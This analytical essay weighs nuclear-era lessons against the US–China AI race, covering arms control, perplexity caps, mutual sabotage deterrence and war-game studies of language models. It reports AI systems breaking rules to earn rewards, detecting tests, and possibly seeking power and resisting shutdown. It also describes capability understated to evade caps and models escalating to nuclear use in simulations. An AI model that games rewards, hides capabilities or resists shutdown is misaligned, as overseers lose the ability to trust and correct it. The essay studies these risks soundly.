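Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 15 percent chance that China is sprinting toward AGI. Founders would talk about AGI with probability 0.95 if it were and 0.8 if it were not, so hearing them do so raises her estimate only to about 17 percent. Beijing would refuse good foreign chips with probability 0.2 if it were sprinting and 0.5 if it were not, so a refusal alone would lower her estimate from 15 percent to about 7 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why China's decisions about chip imports can be stronger evidence of its aims than founders' statements about AGI.

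If Beijing openly rushed to buy chips, outsiders would see it in customs data and company accounts. A change in who uses a data centre would be much harder to detect. A RAND strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States develop better ways of observing advanced AI abroad, including the computing power behind it.

Most of the signs have an innocent explanation when they appear alone. Alibaba might stop publishing its models to make more money from them, and Beijing might allow imports of the H200 chip as part of a trade deal. An innocent explanation would be much harder to find if several competing companies lost their chips and best engineers to the same project within a few months.

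## Where AI differs from the weapons of the past

An analyst who found a missile silo in a satellite photograph knew what it was for. A similar photograph of a large data centre would not show whether it was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and the centre could switch from one to the other overnight. Hatz notes that critics often reject nuclear models for AI because the two technologies are so different. But a difference can also make an old lesson more urgent, so each difference needs to be checked against the specific lesson it is said to invalidate.

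### Civilian uses and private builders

AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses throughout an economy. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI nearly meets the second condition, since a bank and an air force can run the same model on the same chips. Analysts disagree about whether it gives attack the advantage. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI could favour attackers, for example by helping them invent new biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that would protect nuclear forces.

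Because AI has civilian uses, a build-up is also weaker evidence of hostility. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is expansionist. She thinks an expansionist state would have a 95 percent chance of building huge data centres, and a peaceful state would have a 90 percent chance of building them for profit. Seeing the data centres then raises her estimate only to 31 percent, whereas seeing the rival arm raised it to 39 percent in the earlier example. Data centres should therefore alarm a careful analyst less than missiles did, but they also do less to settle arguments about what China wants, so people tend to keep the opinion they started with.

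A country would lose more by giving up AI than by giving up most weapons. President Nixon could renounce germ weapons because his advisers saw little use for them. A country that renounced the most advanced AI would forgo whatever medicines, software and growth it might bring, so renunciation would be harder than Nixon's decision suggests. If a government accepted that loss and outsiders could check that it had, its decision would be a much more convincing signal than Nixon's.

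Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas companies are building AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) warns that competing companies may undervalue national interests. Foreign governments may also mistake a company's decision for a state's, much as American officials mistook a local commander's raid at Pleiku for a provocation ordered by Hanoi. China's commerce ministry came close to this mistake when it treated an essay by Anthropic's chief executive as proof of what the United States was pursuing.

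Private ownership makes a rival easier to judge in one respect. AI companies need customers, so they publish prices, test scores and often the models themselves, whereas the Soviet Union hid its missiles.

### What a limit on AI would count

Arms control has usually depended on things inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are learning to trace what happens inside a model, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence of its dangers that all experts would accept.

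In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits on AI and suggested perplexity as a common measure (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's leaders, proposed that laboratories agree on how smart superintelligence may become and show that they have adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

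Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four words in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is then about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A lower score is better, and perfect prediction would score 1.

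A limit on perplexity would restrict only how well a model predicts text, which is one part of what makes it capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more capable.

A company under such a limit would want its models to look weaker than they are. Khrushchev had the opposite incentive when he boasted about his missiles, so an analyst using the missile gap as a guide would look for the wrong kind of deception. Missile treaties had a milder form of the problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, and both then put more warheads on each missile, but each side could at least observe the other's launchers by satellite.

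A measure that American companies accepted would do little about China unless Chinese companies adopted it too and outsiders could check their figures. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments begin with confidence-building measures, which make military AI programmes more open without limiting them.

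The most practical lesson of the missile gap was to check the intelligence again before building more weapons. In 1961, better photographs led the United States to lower its estimate of Soviet missiles within months. This lesson is harder to apply to AI because photographs cannot show how capable a model is, though satellites can still find the largest data centres and customs records can show where some of the chips went.

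### Copying, theft and speed

Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. So the lesson of 1949, that a monopoly may end years before its owner expects, applies more strongly to AI.

According to Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the Manhattan Project that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The leader would then have little time for safety research once powerful AI was near, so Ord rejects plans that leave most of it until then. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants the United States to build a lead now and use it for safety research later.

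A government that steals a copy of its rival's best model can test what the model can do, which would correct many errors about the rival's capabilities. It would learn much less about how the rival meant to use it.

AI may also improve much faster than missiles did. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI experts what would follow once machines outperformed people at most tasks. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would then advance over ten times faster within five years. At ten times the present speed, an eight-month lead would equal an 80-month lead today. Sceptics such as Fearon answer that even brilliant inventions must still go through procurement and production.

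The speed of AI matters to the historical argument even if the sceptics are right about factories. The missile-gap estimates stayed wrong for about four years, and the United States could tolerate the delay because neither side could deploy a large force quickly. An estimate of AI capability could be out of date before a committee finished discussing it. Fujimoto and Benz add that a treaty's terms might no longer fit the technology by the time they were negotiated. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders worried about the balance of power in five to ten years. A government that expected AI to shift the balance within one year would have less time to find out whether its fear was justified.

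### A race that the winner could lose

Nuclear weapons never had goals of their own, so the nuclear age's closest parallel to the risk from superintelligence is the worry that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of at most three in a million, and that calculations put the real risk below that. Physicists could calculate the risk because they understood the reactions, but nobody can yet do the same for superintelligence.

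Rendall and colleagues count loss of control as the third danger of an AI race, after the familiar dangers of being overtaken and starting a war. They argue that developers cannot be sure which goal a system has acquired, because training rewards the behaviour they want and many different goals can produce that behaviour. Some systems already break rules to earn rewards, and the newest can often tell when someone is testing them. A far more capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power and resist shutdown, since both make almost any goal easier to reach, and it could do enormous harm without being hostile to people.

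A race would make losing control of AI more likely by leaving less time and money for safety research and by encouraging secrecy. Rivals would also find it harder to work together to keep AI under control. If several projects were close to superintelligence, the least careful one might decide the outcome for everyone.

There are several reasons to doubt this argument. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent system would discover sound moral values, though it might not act on them. David Thorstad doubts the premise that AI will improve itself explosively. If he is right, developers may have time to find a bad system and fix it. In a 2023 review of the evidence, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely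 confident either that AI seeking power poses a large risk of human extinction or that it poses none.

That uncertainty matters more in a race than it would elsewhere. Suppose that finishing first and keeping control is worth 10 to a country, a rival's controlled victory costs it 10, and a loss of control by anyone costs it 100:

| Chance of losing control | It finishes first | Its rival finishes first | Nobody builds it |
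|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 10% for both | −1 | −19 | 0 |
| 10% for itself, 30% for its rival | −1 | −37 | 0 |

With a 10 percent risk, winning is worse than having no race at all but still better than coming second, so two frightened countries could keep racing for a prize that neither would want if the other stopped. This weakens the lesson many people draw from Munich, at least when they use it to argue for racing faster, because that argument assumes that beating the rival makes a country safe.

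The last row shows why the risk of losing control can also be an argument for hurrying. A country that thinks its rival is more careless than itself has more reason to finish first, even though the benefits of winning are no larger. Both governments could believe this about each other, but they could not both be right. Each side can therefore also misjudge the other's safety work, and there is little evidence to go on. American testers found a DeepSeek model easy to misuse, but a model that obeys criminals too readily may be no more likely than others to escape its makers' control.

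### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If neither the United States nor China can trust the other to stop, threats might restrain them instead. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former CEO of Google) and Alexandr Wang, opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence on the grounds that China would sabotage it, although Wang had earlier told President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

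Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of what it builds. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it finishes, and a government that expects this will not begin. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. They think MAIM already describes the situation between the superpowers. A rival could go up a ladder of steps:

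1. It spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. It secretly damages the training of the model or makes chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs them.
5. It threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

A state could try to protect its project by putting the data centre deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could interfere during construction.

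For the threats to keep the peace, each side has to judge several things correctly:

| Who has to judge | What it must get right | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The side making the threat | Which project aims at superintelligence | A commercial data centre looks the same |
| | How close the project is | It attacks years too early, or too late |
| | Whether an attack worked | The developers have a copy elsewhere |
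| The side under threat | That its rival can and will attack | The rival keeps its cyberweapons secret |
| | Whether a failure was sabotage | Training can also fail by itself |
| | How far the attack will go | A limited attack looks like the start of a war |

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has 50 very large data centres and one contains a secret superintelligence project. Analysts recognise such a project 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspect 10 percent of ordinary data centres. On average, they will suspect 0.9 sites with a project and 4.9 without one, so any one suspected site has only about a 16 percent chance of containing the project.

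A leader who doubts a warning has a reason to wait under MAD, because enough weapons will survive to strike back later, but a reason to hurry under MAIM, because a rival with superintelligence might be impossible to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to attack to be "common knowledge", yet they recommend cyberattacks that leave few signs. These aims conflict, because a government that blamed a bug for its model's failure would learn nothing about its rival's willingness to attack.

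Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop an AI project. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war to stop it, as Kennedy did over Cuba.

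The critics have some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it did not attack the Soviet programme either. Superintelligence might threaten a rival's survival more directly than either bomb did, so leaders could act differently, but only if they believed the threat was real.

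The proposal's supporters want governments to agree in advance what each step on the ladder means, and to build data centres far from cities. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was breaking the rules. Inspections would prevent several of the mistakes in the table. But two states that allowed them would already have the hardest part of an arms control agreement, and would need the threats less.

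### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Machines might also add misjudgements of their own. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games over 329 turns. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by stronger models. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

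At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time. Three moves ended in all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one case, and in the other two the program escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2.

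The models misjudged each other in familiar ways. On Payne's scale, where all-out war scores 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. GPT-5.2 also mirror-imaged, assuming that its opponents thought as it did. Its own actions usually matched its announcements, so when Claude deliberately went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control.

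A reputation for restraint could also mislead opponents. GPT-5.2 played cautiously in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and won six, partly because its opponents had come to expect caution. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the different stories in those games.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design with many more answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. Eight American and Chinese models each chose a recommendation from a fixed set of actions, answering every version of a question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatening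 to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

Repeated decisions explain part of the gap between these results and Payne's. His games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models, the stories and each side's escalation provoking the other. A test that asks for one decision at a time may therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a long crisis.

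The models in Jensen's study were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

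Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier American-Chinese war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Payne's scenarios also encouraged risk, since some included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". But human advisers can make dangerous misjudgements too. Kennedy's wanted to invade Cuba when there were nearly 100 battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. The experiments therefore show that language models make the kinds of mistakes Jervis described, but they cannot show how often a real government would make worse ones without the models.

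Leaders seem unlikely to let a model decide whether to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to promise human control because neither would have considered anything else. Models are more likely to affect the information that reaches a leader. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the American armed forces are developing a command system that uses AI to help organise and analyse incoming reports, and they plan to connect nuclear command and communications to it. The KGB used a computer model for a similar purpose in the 1980s. A president who made the final decision could still be acting on a machine's mistaken account of what the other side was doing.

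### Whether nuclear analogies misdirect policy

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that it has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI. In February 2025, the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide whether to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a launch order leads directly to harm, while a released model causes harm later, when other people misuse it. A policy focused on which country builds the most powerful model first could miss that danger. Gibbons wants the government to have space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. The Manhattan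 Project is a poor guide to that, because its purpose was to save time.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, similarly warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The historian Adam Tooze objects to historical analogies more generally. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people choose comparisons with reassuring endings, such as an arms race that the superpowers managed and the West won. His criticism fits the Cold War analogy, but people also constantly invoke Munich and 1914, which both ended in world wars.

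The usual reply to these critics is that much of what went wrong in the Cold War had little to do with nuclear physics. The US Air Force overestimated Soviet missiles partly because a large Soviet force would justify a larger American one. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on a book of the same name by the historian Benjamin Wilson, describes scientists who advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private. The essay finds many parallels in today's arguments about AI. Secrecy can do similar harm whatever the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe, cited in Hatz's review, concluded from the early nuclear years that it can damage a government's own deliberations as well as its rivals' trust.

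This is a good defence of the lessons about people and institutions. An official who knows the history of the missile gap has reason to ask who would gain from a high estimate of Chinese AI, whatever the technology. But someone who knows that officials exaggerate still has to learn how to measure a model or inspect a data centre. Copying a nuclear treaty would work only if AI and nuclear weapons were more alike. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is more urgent than building international rules and should come first, and they believe the same is true of nuclear weapons.

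The table lists the main lessons of the historical cases and the difference that affects each one most.

| Lesson and case | Difference | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Look again before building (missile gap) | Nobody can count AI capability | Weaker: better evidence may not settle the matter |
| Scientists can refuse to start a sprint (German bomb) | Companies build AI for profit | Weaker: work continues without a government project |
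| A monopoly may end early (Soviet bomb) | Spies can copy a finished model | Stronger |
| Fear can look like aggression (early 1980s) | Civilian and military AI look alike, and AI may improve quickly | Stronger: less evidence and less time |
| Promises need checking (germ weapons) | Ordinary companies can hide dangerous work | Stronger, but harder to act on |
| Firmness stops an aggressor (Munich) | The winner may lose control | Weaker as a case for a sprint |
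| A rival may want something else (Vietnam) | None that matters much | Unchanged |
| Leaders may not control their own forces (Cuba) | AI systems may act without orders | Stronger |
| Interested parties inflate threats (missile gap) | Companies profit from the race | Unchanged, with more interested parties |
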